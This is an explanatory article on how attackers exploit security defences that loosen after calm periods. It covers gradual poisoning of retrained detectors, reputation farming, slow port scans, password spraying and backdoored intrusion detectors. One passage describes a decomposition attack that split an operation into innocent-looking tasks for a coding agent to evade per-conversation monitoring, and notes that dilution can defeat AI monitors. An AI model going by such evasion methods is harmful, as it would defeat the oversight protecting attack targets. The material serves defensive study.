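# Can attackers exploit safety systems that relax after periods of calm?

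## How a defence relaxes and what an attacker gains from waiting

Many security systems are adaptive defences, meaning that their strictness, or what they treat as normal, changes with recent events. For example, a network intrusion detector updates its model of ordinary traffic every week, a marketplace lets a seller with two years of good ratings list more expensive goods, and a login page clears its count of failed passwords after an hour. Such defences usually loosen in calm periods. An attacker who knows this can behave well, or move slowly, until the defence has loosened enough to attack.

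Attackers have exploited defences that relax after periods of calm, in experiments and in real incidents. How well this works depends on a few design choices: how quickly the defence accepts new behaviour as normal, how long it keeps old evidence, how much a trusted actor can do in one go, and whether anyone still inspects a share of actions after a long calm.

The idea predates computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) repeats security lore from a 1948 source that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, because staff used to false alarms will be slack if it rings.

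### Why defenders loosen at all

Most detectors score each event by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false positives, and a higher one does the reverse.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the defence wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to an enormous number of events. If a service has one million sessions a day, ten of them attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% will catch nine attacks on an average day. It will also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, which is about 10,000 false alarms. An analyst who opens an alarm at random has a 9 in 10,009 chance of finding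 an attack, which is less than one in a thousand. At five minutes per alarm, checking one day's alarms would take more than 800 hours.

Catching more attacks barely helps. A detector that found all ten would raise the analyst's odds to 10 in 10,010. Nearly everything depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
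| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

The table is too favourable to the defender because it holds detection at 90% throughout. In practice, loosening the threshold to get rid of false alarms also lets some attacks through.

People tend to ignore how rare the thing they are looking for is, which statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a small computer installation that has a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Real security teams see a far smaller share of genuine alarms. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day at one US supercomputing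 centre, of which 0.01% were related to a successful attack. In another 49%, the rule had worked correctly but the activity had an ordinary business explanation. A more accurate rule would not remove those alerts, so somebody has to decide to stop looking at them.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, report that overloaded analysts write blanket rules that silence whole groups of alerts, and skim the rest by severity score. A less visible way to silence alerts is to add an exclusion, a line that makes a detection rule ignore one program known to be harmless. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. Each exclusion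 made sense when it was written, but while someone is responsible for adding one as soon as the false alarms start, no one is responsible for removing it later.

When a defence relaxes automatically, the attacker's own conduct is one of the causes, whereas an attacker facing a defence that people loosened by hand mostly has to look for the gap.

### Relearning, trust and forgetting

An adaptive defence can relax by relearning what is normal, which allows gradual poisoning; by extending trust to an actor, which allows reputation farming; or by dropping old evidence, which allows slow probing.

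**Relearning the baseline.** A detector's baseline is its current picture of normal behaviour, against which it compares new events. A baseline that never changes becomes outdated. *METANOIA* (2025), a paper on intrusion detectors that keep learning, gives the example of a user who switches to a different working environment. The change is harmless, but a detector with the old baseline produces a stream of false positives. Such shifts are called concept drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes two ways to keep up with them. Some systems retrain only when they detect a statistically significant change, while others update continuously on whatever data comes in.

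Some of the data a detector relearns from may come from the attacker. In gradual poisoning, also known as a boiling-frog attack, the attacker feeds the detector data that is slightly more abnormal at each step, until the real attack looks normal. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic exceeds last week's level by more than 20%. A jump from 100 units to 200 would trigger the alarm, but growth of 15% a week would not, even though traffic would reach 201 units after five weeks. The detector misses this growth because it compares each week with a baseline that the previous week has already raised.

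MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, points out that the defender installs the corrupted model as a routine update. The attacker therefore does not need to break into the detector.

Checking everyone equally closely takes a lot of work, and a long clean record is evidence of honesty. So marketplaces, lenders and online services check newcomers closely and let established accounts do more with less scrutiny. Attackers can exploit this through reputation farming, which means behaving well to earn trust and abusing it later. The record accurately describes an attacker's past behaviour, but the attacker chooses when it stops predicting what they will do next.

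Some attackers use up their reputation in a single large fraud. In an on-off attack, the attacker instead alternates good and bad behaviour so that their trust score never falls far enough to matter. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey of such scoring systems, describes these attackers as honest most of the time, which makes them hard to catch promptly. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a pattern in which the attacker restores trust just before exploiting it again. For example, if a marketplace counts every sale equally and suspends sellers whose positive ratings drop below 90%, a seller can cheat one customer in ten indefinitely.

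**Forgetting old evidence.** A window is the set of recent events that a defence still considers. Windows exist partly because data keeps arriving and, as Khan and Sadaoui note, storing all of it is impractical. Another argument for them is fairness, since a customer who mistyped a password in March should not be closer to a lockout in June. In the simplest design, the system holds a fixed number of recent events, and each new event replaces the oldest.

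Slow probing means testing a defence so rarely, or from so many places, that no counter reaches its limit. If a login page locks an account after five failures within an hour, a guesser who tries once every fifteen minutes makes 96 attempts a day and never triggers the lock. Spreading the attempts over many addresses works similarly against a counter that tracks each address separately. A related method is dilution, in which the attacker mixes harmful actions with so many harmless ones that the average, or the window, looks clean.

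Some defences have little memory to exploit. A standard monitor for an AI system judges only the current conversation, while a stateful monitor also takes into account a record of the user's earlier actions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends that record across many users and cites a real case as the reason. Attackers used Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, against thirty targets by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent, a method known as a decomposition attack. Anthropic identified the attack later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A stateful monitor is the natural defence against this method, but its record also has to end somewhere, so an attacker would need to find out how far back it goes.

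Real systems often combine these features. A detector that retrains on a sliding window, for example, both learns from new data and discards old data. This makes poisoning easier because the older, legitimate examples are gone and the attacker has to outweigh only the recent ones.

### What waiting costs, and what the attacker has to know

How much an attacker loses by waiting varies a lot between attacks. The obvious loss is time. Poisoning a detector that retrains weekly takes weeks, and in the meantime the defender may fix the weakness the attacker hoped to use or change a password the attacker has stolen.

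Good behaviour can be the attacker's bigger expense if it has to be real. A fraudulent seller must ship actual goods and a fraudulent borrower must repay loans, but sending harmless network traffic costs almost nothing. Two systems can therefore require equally long records that cost an attacker very different amounts to build, and comparing those costs seems to be one of the more useful ways to tell strong trust systems from weak ones.

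Spreading probes over many accounts takes a supply of identities, and *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* ties the feasibility of attacks that use many fake identities to how easily new ones can be obtained. Easily obtained identities also weaken punishment, because an attacker with a ruined reputation can abandon the account and return under a new name with a fresh score. Researchers call this whitewashing. It works best where newcomers start with a fair amount of trust, because an attacker who starts with none has to earn it again through good behaviour.

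An attacker who waits also risks being noticed, because preparation leaves traces and longer preparation usually leaves more. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn in *The security of machine learning* that a spammer who tests many variants against a filter may stand out because of the number of tests. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the gain from the final attack outweighs all the resources and risk that went into preparing it.

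The attacker also needs information. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers know the system fully, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can observe, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Gradual poisoning tends to require the most knowledge, because the attacker has to know roughly what the detector measures, whether the attacker's own data will enter the training set, and when retraining happens. Barreno and colleagues observe that poisoning a spam filter is useless unless the filter retrains on the poisoned data before the real campaign starts.

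Reputation farming requires much less knowledge of the defence. Marketplaces publish their rating rules and lenders tell customers their credit limits, so the attacker can often see the state of the defence on an account page. For slow probing, the attacker needs to know the limit, the length of the window, and whether the system counts by account, by address or by something harder to change. An attacker can sometimes learn these by trial and error if the defence blocks attempts openly, but learns much less if it logs them without giving any sign.

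Secrecy is weak protection, though. Barreno and colleagues assume in their analysis that the attacker knows the learning method, following the usual practice in security research of overestimating the opponent.

### How this differs from ordinary evasion

In ordinary evasion, the attacker disguises the attack without changing the defence, as when a spammer misspells a suspicious word. Barreno and colleagues call such attacks exploratory, and they call attacks that change what the detector learns causative. In their example of a causative attack, a spammer first sends harmless messages that use words from a planned advertisement, so that a filter that retrains on incoming mail learns to treat those words as harmless. NIST makes nearly the same distinction based on timing, with poisoning happening during training and evasion after the model is in use.

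A rough test of whether an attack depends on the defence changing over time is to imagine the defence frozen on its first day, so that its baseline and trust levels never update and its records never expire. The misspelled spam still gets through. Gradual poisoning fails because the attacker can no longer shift the baseline, and reputation farming fails because good behaviour no longer earns a new account more trust. Slow probing is harder to classify. It does not change what the detector has learned, so it counts as exploratory under Barreno and colleagues' definition, but it still depends on the defence changing over time, because a counter that never expired would eventually reach its limit.

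The distinction between evasion and poisoning affects both how defenders should test a detector and how they should fix it. Testing today's detector against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance to evasion, but gives almost no information about what it will accept after two months of gradual poisoning. Retraining on fresh data is a standard response to new disguises, but gradual poisoning depends on that retraining.

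## Slow port scans and password guessing

The simplest defence that relaxes is a counter that resets, such as a login page's count of wrong passwords. If the page locks an account after ten failures within ten minutes, an attacker can make nine guesses in each of the day's 144 ten-minute windows, or 1,296 a day, without locking the account.

How much that matters depends on the password. At that rate, an attacker could try the thousand most common passwords in less than a day, but would need more than 400,000 years to try every combination of eight lower-case letters.

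One fix is to stop clearing the count of failed logins. If the page locks an account after ten failures in total, however far apart, the attacker gets only nine guesses. But honest users would get locked out too. Someone who logs in twice a day and mistypes one password in twenty makes a mistake every ten days, and would be locked out after about 100 days. A company with 5,000 such employees would have to unlock 50 accounts a day.

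NIST's current login rules for US government systems mostly avoid this problem. They allow at most 100 consecutive failures, after which the system must disable the password until the user registers it again. The count does not reset with time, but it should reset after a successful login. A person who mistypes one password in twenty will practically never fail 100 times in a row.

This counter still relaxes, but only when the account's owner logs in and resets it. If the owner logs in twice a day, an attacker can make 99 guesses before each login, or nearly 200 a day. On an account that nobody uses, the attacker gets 99 guesses in total.

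Strict limits also let an attacker lock people out on purpose, by entering wrong passwords until the account closes. MITRE's *Brute Force* warns that too strict a lockout policy can make a whole environment unusable. For fingerprint and face recognition, NIST combines a delay with a cap: after five failures in a row, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 50 it must switch the method off. (Systems that also check for fakes may allow twice as many failures.)

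### A scan test without a clock

Intruders often begin with a port scan, trying many addresses on a network to find machines that run a vulnerable service. Early scan detectors counted how many addresses a source contacted within a set time. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, by default flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. A scanner that tried four addresses a minute stayed under that limit and still covered 5,760 addresses a day.

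*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) proposed a test that does not depend on the speed of a scan. Scanners do not know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts to connect fail, whereas honest visitors usually follow a name or a link to a working machine. In logs from two research laboratories, most remote computers that the laboratories had not already identified as hostile reached either all of the addresses they tried or none of them.

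The test, called Threshold Random Walk, keeps a suspicion ratio for each remote computer. The ratio measures how much more likely the computer's record of successful and failed connections would be if it were a scanner than if it were benign. The ratio starts at 1. Jung and colleagues assumed that benign computers succeed in 80% of their attempts and scanners in 20%. A scanner's attempt is then four times as likely to fail as a benign computer's (80% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

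The error rates the defender will accept determine the decision thresholds. Jung and colleagues wanted to detect at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of honest computers. Dividing 0.99 by 0.01 gives an upper threshold of 99, and the lower threshold is 1/99. The test declares a computer a scanner at the upper threshold and honest at the lower one.

| First contacts so far | Suspicion ratio | Decision |
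|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 4 | keep watching |
| 3 failures | 64 | keep watching |
| 3 failures, 1 success | 16 | keep watching |
| 4 failures | 256 | scanner |
| 4 successes | 1/256 | honest |

One success cancels one failure, so the test flags a computer once its failures outnumber its successes by four. If the assumed success rates are right, a benign computer has a 1 in 257 chance of reaching the upper threshold before the lower one.

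The calculation does not use time, so waiting between attempts does not reduce the ratio. A scanner that tries one address an hour reaches a ratio of 256 after four failures, just like one that tries a hundred a second. The experiment could not check this for very slow scans, because each log covered only 24 hours. When the logs ended, the test had not reached a decision on 11 of 83 computers infected with known worms (programs that spread by scanning), because those computers had contacted too few addresses.

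Jung and colleagues compared the test with Snort and with Bro, the detector that both laboratories already used, which flagged a source after 20 different addresses. These are the results at the larger laboratory:

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Average addresses a known scanner reached first | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
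| Apparently harmless computers flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |

The row for known scanners is the most convincing, although Bro has a perfect score there only because its own alarms defined the group. The sequential test found the same scanners after about a fifth as many contacts. The row for suspected scanners is weaker evidence because Jung and colleagues labelled a computer as suspect if at least 80% of its contacts failed, which is almost the property the test detects. They call their argument "nearly circular".

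The comparison also left out computers that had contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test cannot classify them. This removed nearly 99% of the 54,921 suspects at that laboratory. Some were probably honest visitors with an outdated link, but an attacker who spread a scan over many computers would look the same.

### Buying credit and filling the memory

Since successes lower the ratio, an attacker might try to pile up easy ones, for example by loading the laboratory's public home page a thousand times. The test prevents this by counting only the first contact with each address, so each success that offsets a failure has to come from a different working machine.

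Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a scanner could still hide failed contacts by mixing in contacts with servers it knows are working. This is a form of dilution, which also threatens monitors for AI systems. If failures and successes alternate exactly, the ratio moves between 4 and 1 indefinitely. But only the first contact with each machine counts, so a scanner that knows 20 servers can hide at most 23 failures.

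A more serious weakness is that the published procedure permanently stops examining a computer once it has declared it honest. The test never discards a failure because time has passed, but an attacker who first makes harmless contact with four known servers can then scan freely.

A simple fix is to keep testing and never let the ratio fall below 1, so that nobody can save up successes for later. This causes more false alarms, because an honest computer is never permanently cleared. One that succeeds 80% of the time would trigger a false alarm about once every 560 new addresses it contacts. That is tolerable for an ordinary visitor, but not for a web crawler, which may contact hundreds of addresses in a day. Crawlers and proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic) already caused 29 of the original test's 33 false alarms at the larger laboratory.

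Memory also limits the test, because it has to store which addresses each remote computer has contacted, and the larger laboratory saw 190,928 remote computers in one day. An attacker can flood the test with connection requests from forged source addresses, each of which creates a new record. Jung and colleagues warn that if the defender caps the memory, an attacker can fill it and then scan unnoticed. Deleting the oldest records to make room would not help much, since the defence would again cover only a limited window of time, which the attacker could shorten by sending more traffic.

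Jung and colleagues did not try to detect scans spread over many sources. Each source can fail three times without crossing the threshold, so about 44,000 sources could cover all 131,836 addresses at the larger laboratory. That was a lot of machines in 2004, but some groups now operate on a large scale. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and two other US agencies, describes a platform that distributes scanning work across a pool of machines and processed over two million scanning and intrusion-testing tasks on one day in 2024. The group also routes traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial proxy services, where it mixes with legitimate users' traffic. The advisory does not give the number of addresses each source tried per target, so it is unclear whether a sequential test would have caught these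 scans.

The assumed success rates can also become outdated. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services now come and go on many networks, so honest visitors fail more often. If their success rate fell to 60%, a failure would only double the ratio, and the test would need seven failures in a row instead of four.

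Ignoring speed is also a weakness against very fast scanners. The test has to wait briefly to see whether each connection gets an answer, and a worm can send many more requests in the meantime. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) therefore combines an improved sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections.

### Password spraying and the attack on Microsoft

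Password guessers can stay under an account's limit on failed logins by spreading their guesses over many accounts. In password spraying, the attacker tries one common password on every account, then repeats this with another password. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI called this the "low-and-slow" method in an alert archived by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and noted that lockout policies commonly allowed three to five bad attempts in a set period. A spray that tries each account once per period stays below those limits.

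Microsoft fell victim to such an attack, which it detected on 12 January 2024. The company's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each to avoid detection and lockouts. They also sent the attempts through residential proxies, which are internet connections that households also use, so a counter for each source address would have recorded few attempts.

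One guess worked on an old test account outside Microsoft's production systems. The account did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. From there the attackers found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and they used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

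Microsoft did not report how many guesses the attackers made, so it is impossible to tell how much stricter a counter would have had to be. The company identified the attack by reviewing logs of mailbox activity, which showed what the intruders did after they got in. It also wrote that a team setting up the same test environment in 2024 would have had to turn on multi-factor authentication. The rules had become stricter, but the old account still did not meet them, and the old application had kept its access.

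Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a separate series of attacks in which a network of hijacked routers made only one sign-in attempt per account per day in about 80% of cases. The counter at the start of this section would have allowed 1,296 attempts a day. NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures would not have stopped the guessing on an account in daily use either, because the owner's next login clears the count. Schneier's *IoT Devices in Password-Spraying Botnet* (2024) quotes Microsoft's conclusion that watching for repeated failures from one address or on one account will not detect this activity.

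### Counting across accounts, and multi-factor login

A defender can instead add up failures across all accounts. In the company with 5,000 employees, honest typing mistakes produce about 500 failed logins a day. A spray that tries every account once adds 5,000 more, which is easy to see in the total even though no single account has more than a few failures. A spray against 20 accounts adds only 20, about as much as the total varies from day to day. Midnight Blizzard targeted a limited number of accounts, which made this total less useful too.

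Login providers can find patterns that no single organisation could find alone, because they can compare failed logins across many customers. Microsoft explained in an older post that when attackers spread a password spray over many customers, each may see only one or two failed logins a day from it. However, the password-spray alert that Microsoft recommended to customers after the 2024 attack goes off only once a guess has succeeded, so it shortens an intrusion but does not prevent it.

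Attackers also change their methods quickly. In June 2026, the security company Huntress recorded a spray of more than 81 million login attempts in two weeks, all from one range of internet addresses that a defender could block with a single rule. The spray compromised at least 78 accounts in 64 organisations, or about one for every million attempts, according to The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026). By July, Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* reports, attackers were rotating through roughly 12,800 addresses and making about 900 attempts from each, while still making about 1.5 million attempts a day in total. These figures come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, but they agree with what government agencies report. In October 2026, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking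 Tools* (2026), co-written with agencies from several other countries, listed password spraying of email servers among the methods of groups that were stealing data worldwide.

The October advisory recommends multi-factor authentication for all services. Unlike a counter, this protection works even if the guesses go unnoticed. An attacker who finds the right password after a year of guessing still needs the second factor, and a long quiet period does not make that factor easier to obtain.

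Some accounts lack this protection, and they tend to be ones that no person uses. The Hacker News' *TeamFiltration Campaign Compromises Seven Microsoft 365 Accounts Using Default Passwords* (September 2026) reported on a campaign against more than 5,700 accounts in 28 organisations. The attackers got into seven accounts, all of them service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and all still had their default passwords. A program cannot read a code from a phone, so defenders have to protect such accounts in other ways, such as accepting logins only from known machines. After its own breach, Microsoft advised customers to list every account and application with high privileges and to look most closely at those no longer in use.

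## A network traffic detector retrained every week

Unlike a login counter, which relaxes by forgetting, a detector that retrains on recent traffic relaxes by learning from it, so attackers can poison it gradually. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel ran the founding experiment on this kind of attack. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gave the first results, and *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a defence. The most detailed account is Nelson's thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010).

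The detector the researchers attacked watches an internet backbone, the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between cities. It is meant to notice sudden floods of traffic, such as a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a target so much data that it stops working.

### How the detector works

A backbone operator wants to know how much traffic flows from each city to every other. The operator can easily measure the load on each link, but that load mixes many of these flows together. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed looking for floods directly in the link loads. They had noticed that the loads rise and fall together, so a few patterns explain most of the variation.

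Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those patterns. It treats each reading of all the loads as a point in a space with one dimension per link, then finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In the network the Berkeley group studied, four directions captured most of the variation in 54 link loads. The detector splits every new reading into a part that lies along these four directions and a leftover part, the residual. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

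Suppose a network has two links that always carry equal traffic, so all normal readings lie on a diagonal line. A flood that adds 40 units to the first link alone moves the reading about 28 units away from the line. If the threshold is 20 units, the detector catches the flood.

The researchers assumed that the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's readings, minus any that the detector had flagged as abnormal. Removing flagged readings may not prevent poisoning, because last week's detector did the flagging and the attacker may already have influenced it.

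### Why extra traffic misleads it

PCA treats the directions with the most variation as normal. If an attacker sends irregular amounts of extra traffic along a route, the load there varies more, and one of the main directions tilts towards that route. A later flood along the same route resembles a pattern the detector has learned and leaves a smaller residual.

In the two-link example, suppose the attacker's extra traffic on the first link varies independently of the ordinary traffic and has twice its variance. The angle between the main direction and the first link's axis then falls from 45 degrees to 22.5 degrees. The same flood of 40 units now leaves a residual of about 15, below the threshold of 20. The real detector also recalculates its threshold from the poisoned data, which can raise the threshold and help the attacker further.

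The attacker in the experiment controls equipment or customers at one site. This attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or delete anyone else's, and cannot falsify the load reports that reach the detector. The researchers compared three levels of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker adds traffic at random times.
- A locally informed attacker sees the current load on one link and adds the most traffic when that link is already busy.
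- A globally informed attacker knows the load on every link, including future loads, and calculates where extra traffic would do the most damage.

In practice, no attacker could have global knowledge of the network. The researchers included that case to find out how bad the attack could get. The calculation put all the extra traffic on the route of the planned flood, so an attacker at one site is already in the right place to add it and lacks only information about the rest of the network.

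### Poisoning within one week

The data came from Abilene, a backbone network for US research institutions, which had 12 sites and 144 flows between them. The data covered 24 weeks in 2004, with a reading every five minutes, or 2,016 a week. For the main experiment, the researchers poisoned one week of data from August, trained the detector on that week, and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute interval, or 290,304 floods per test.

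Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. In the 2008 results, a locally informed attacker doubled this rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links, and raised it to 24% by adding 10%. In the full study, adding 10% raised the rate to 28% for a locally informed attacker and 38% for a globally informed one. With 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker evaded detection about 90% of the time, but Nelson thinks that much extra traffic would probably attract attention.

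An attacker cannot rely on a 28% chance of evasion. The attacker could try again after a failure, as Rubinstein and colleagues point out, although each failure would give the operator an alarm to investigate.

The operator could lower the threshold to compensate, but the poisoned detector is also worse at telling floods from ordinary traffic. With 20% extra traffic, it did little better than random guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues report that using more than four principal components did not help either.

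### Poisoning over several weeks

In the longer experiment, the attacker waited through a clean first week and then added a little more traffic each week. The researchers tried four growth rates for the average traffic on the attacked links, from 1% to 15% a week. Within three weeks, the detector was missing 50% of floods when traffic grew 5% a week and more than 70% when it grew 15%.

At the three slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the attacker's traffic during the weekly clean-up, so roughly 95% went into the next round of training. At 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same level because the detector had learned from too much poisoned data to recognise more of it.

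An attacker with only one week would have needed to add about 18% to reach the same 50% chance of evasion. Nelson contrasts this with the 5% weekly increase, but three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so the slower attacker adds nearly as much traffic in total. The slow attack's advantage is that no single week contains a large jump. An operator who compared the traffic with that of a month earlier would see the whole increase, but a month of legitimate growth could look the same.

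### Replacing variance with medians

The researchers' remedy, Antidote, comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a small amount of bad data cannot move far. Antidote replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. Variance squares each reading's distance from the average, so extreme readings have a huge influence on it.

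For the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 200, the standard deviation rises to 45 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker would have to control half of the readings to move the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far.

Antidote looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation. No efficient exact method exists, so it searches many candidate directions for a good approximation. It also needs a new alarm threshold. The original formula assumed that residuals follow a bell curve, but real residuals include more extreme values, and with the new directions the old threshold would have flagged too much normal traffic. Antidote again uses medians, this time to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

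In the one-week experiment, Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any given amount of locally informed poisoning. It did even better against the globally informed attacker, but that attacker had optimised the extra traffic against the original detector. Random extra traffic worked about as well as before. The difference between the detectors was larger over several weeks:

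| Weekly growth | Floods missed by original detector | Floods missed by Antidote | Poison rejected by Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | rises over many weeks | under 20% after ten weeks | about 9% |
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | under 20% after ten weeks | about 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | peaks within weeks, then falls | rises over time |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | peaks within weeks, then falls | rises over time |

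Against Antidote, an attacker who increases the extra traffic quickly eventually becomes less successful, because that traffic grows faster than the detector's estimate of normal traffic and more of it gets thrown out. The slow schedules still gradually raise the share of missed floods a little, although it seems to level off.

When nobody attacked, Antidote was slightly worse than the original detector on average, by a margin that Nelson calls insignificant. It was already better with 5% extra traffic.

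### How far the results carry

This evidence all comes from one network and from simulated attacks. Every simulated flood was the same size, whether the route was busy or quiet. The attacker also starts with control of customers or a router at a site on the backbone, which is already a serious breach.

The results over several weeks are also limited because they come from artificial traffic. The researchers had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much from week to week that the original detector often performed badly even without poisoning, so they generated traffic with stable weekly patterns. Nelson argues that such data is the easiest case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right, but the same argument weakens the case for Antidote, because its success over several weeks was also on easy data. Operators retrain detectors because traffic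 changes, and this experiment did not test whether Antidote can reject poison while accepting legitimate changes in traffic.

The original detector may also have been weak. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found that the detector was difficult to tune on Abilene and on a second backbone, even without an attacker. The poisoning experiments used the two weeks of Abilene data on which the detector performed best.

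Nelson did not determine which attack on Antidote would be the most damaging. Experiments can test only the attacks their designers thought of, but for some simpler detectors, researchers have proved limits on what any poisoning attack can achieve.

### Newer detectors that keep learning

Many recent intrusion detectors are neural networks trained on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. Training these networks on new attacks can make them lose the ability to detect old ones, a problem PCA did not have. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that prevents this with a replay buffer, a store of old examples mixed into every update. Accuracy on a standard set of network traffic was 0.5% with plain retraining and over 99.9% with the buffer.

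A replay buffer doesn't reliably protect against gradual poisoning. The detector no longer depends only on recent data, but a corrupted example in the buffer returns at every update. When Ariffin and colleagues swapped the labels of stored examples, accuracy fell to 0.5% even in the smallest setting they tested. An operator would notice that immediately. Their other attack planted a backdoor, which makes the detector ignore traffic with a chosen trigger, in this case a timing pattern. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while 95% to 100% of the traffic with the trigger got through.

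Changing stored examples takes more access than sending traffic, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the Abilene ones. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one example in 100,000. Antidote's attackers had to shift the detector's overall model of normal traffic, whereas a backdoor adds only one exception, so robust statistics would probably help less against backdoors.

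Some newer systems, unlike Antidote, favour unusual data. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) describes SSF, a network detector that responds to a significant change in traffic by selecting the new examples that show the change most clearly and discarding outdated ones. This helps it learn new behaviour quickly, but it also means an attacker's unusual examples are more likely to be selected. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines such an attack on malware classifiers, where the defender retrains on the samples that differ most from the old data. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs but keeps their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the poison.

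Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five detectors that update continuously, using traffic from internet-connected household devices. When 40% of the training labels were changed at random, one detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 19%, while two others stayed at 94.2%. Those two were probably not robust. Their accuracy, precision and recall match those of a program that puts every event into the larger class, and their scores were the same when no labels were changed. The experiment is also weak evidence about slow attacks, because 40% is a very large share of labels to change.

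The same study tried adversarial training, which adds poisoned examples to the training data so the detector learns to cope with them. This helped some detectors but made others much worse. With no attack, one detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 11%, a far larger drop than Antidote caused. Alarms for changing data were not a dependable warning either. On one detector, the most sensitive alarm went off 13 times whether the labels were clean or 40% of them had been changed.

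Another option is to check each update before installing it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* studies when a retrained detector should replace the current one, and finds that other recent adaptive systems don't compare the two. This check should catch an update that ruins overall accuracy, but it might miss a backdoor.

Nelson had found a similar gap with a spam filter. His defence trained the filter with and without each new message, and rejected messages that made it less accurate on a set of test emails. It rejected every message from an attack meant to make the filter useless, but also about 3% of ordinary messages. Against an attack meant to block one particular future email, it rejected only 7% to 25% of the messages, probably because the test emails had little in common with the target. Spelter and colleagues propose instead to look for the features a trigger might use, and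 to compare the detector's behaviour with a separate baseline model's.

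## What can be proved about a detector that learns from recent traffic

One simple detector flags web requests that are too far from the average of past requests. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved limits on how far an attacker could shift that average by poisoning the data. Their results show how much protection comes from keeping old data, how much is lost by using a limited window, and why the attacker's share of the data matters more than either.

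### The detector and the attacker's best move

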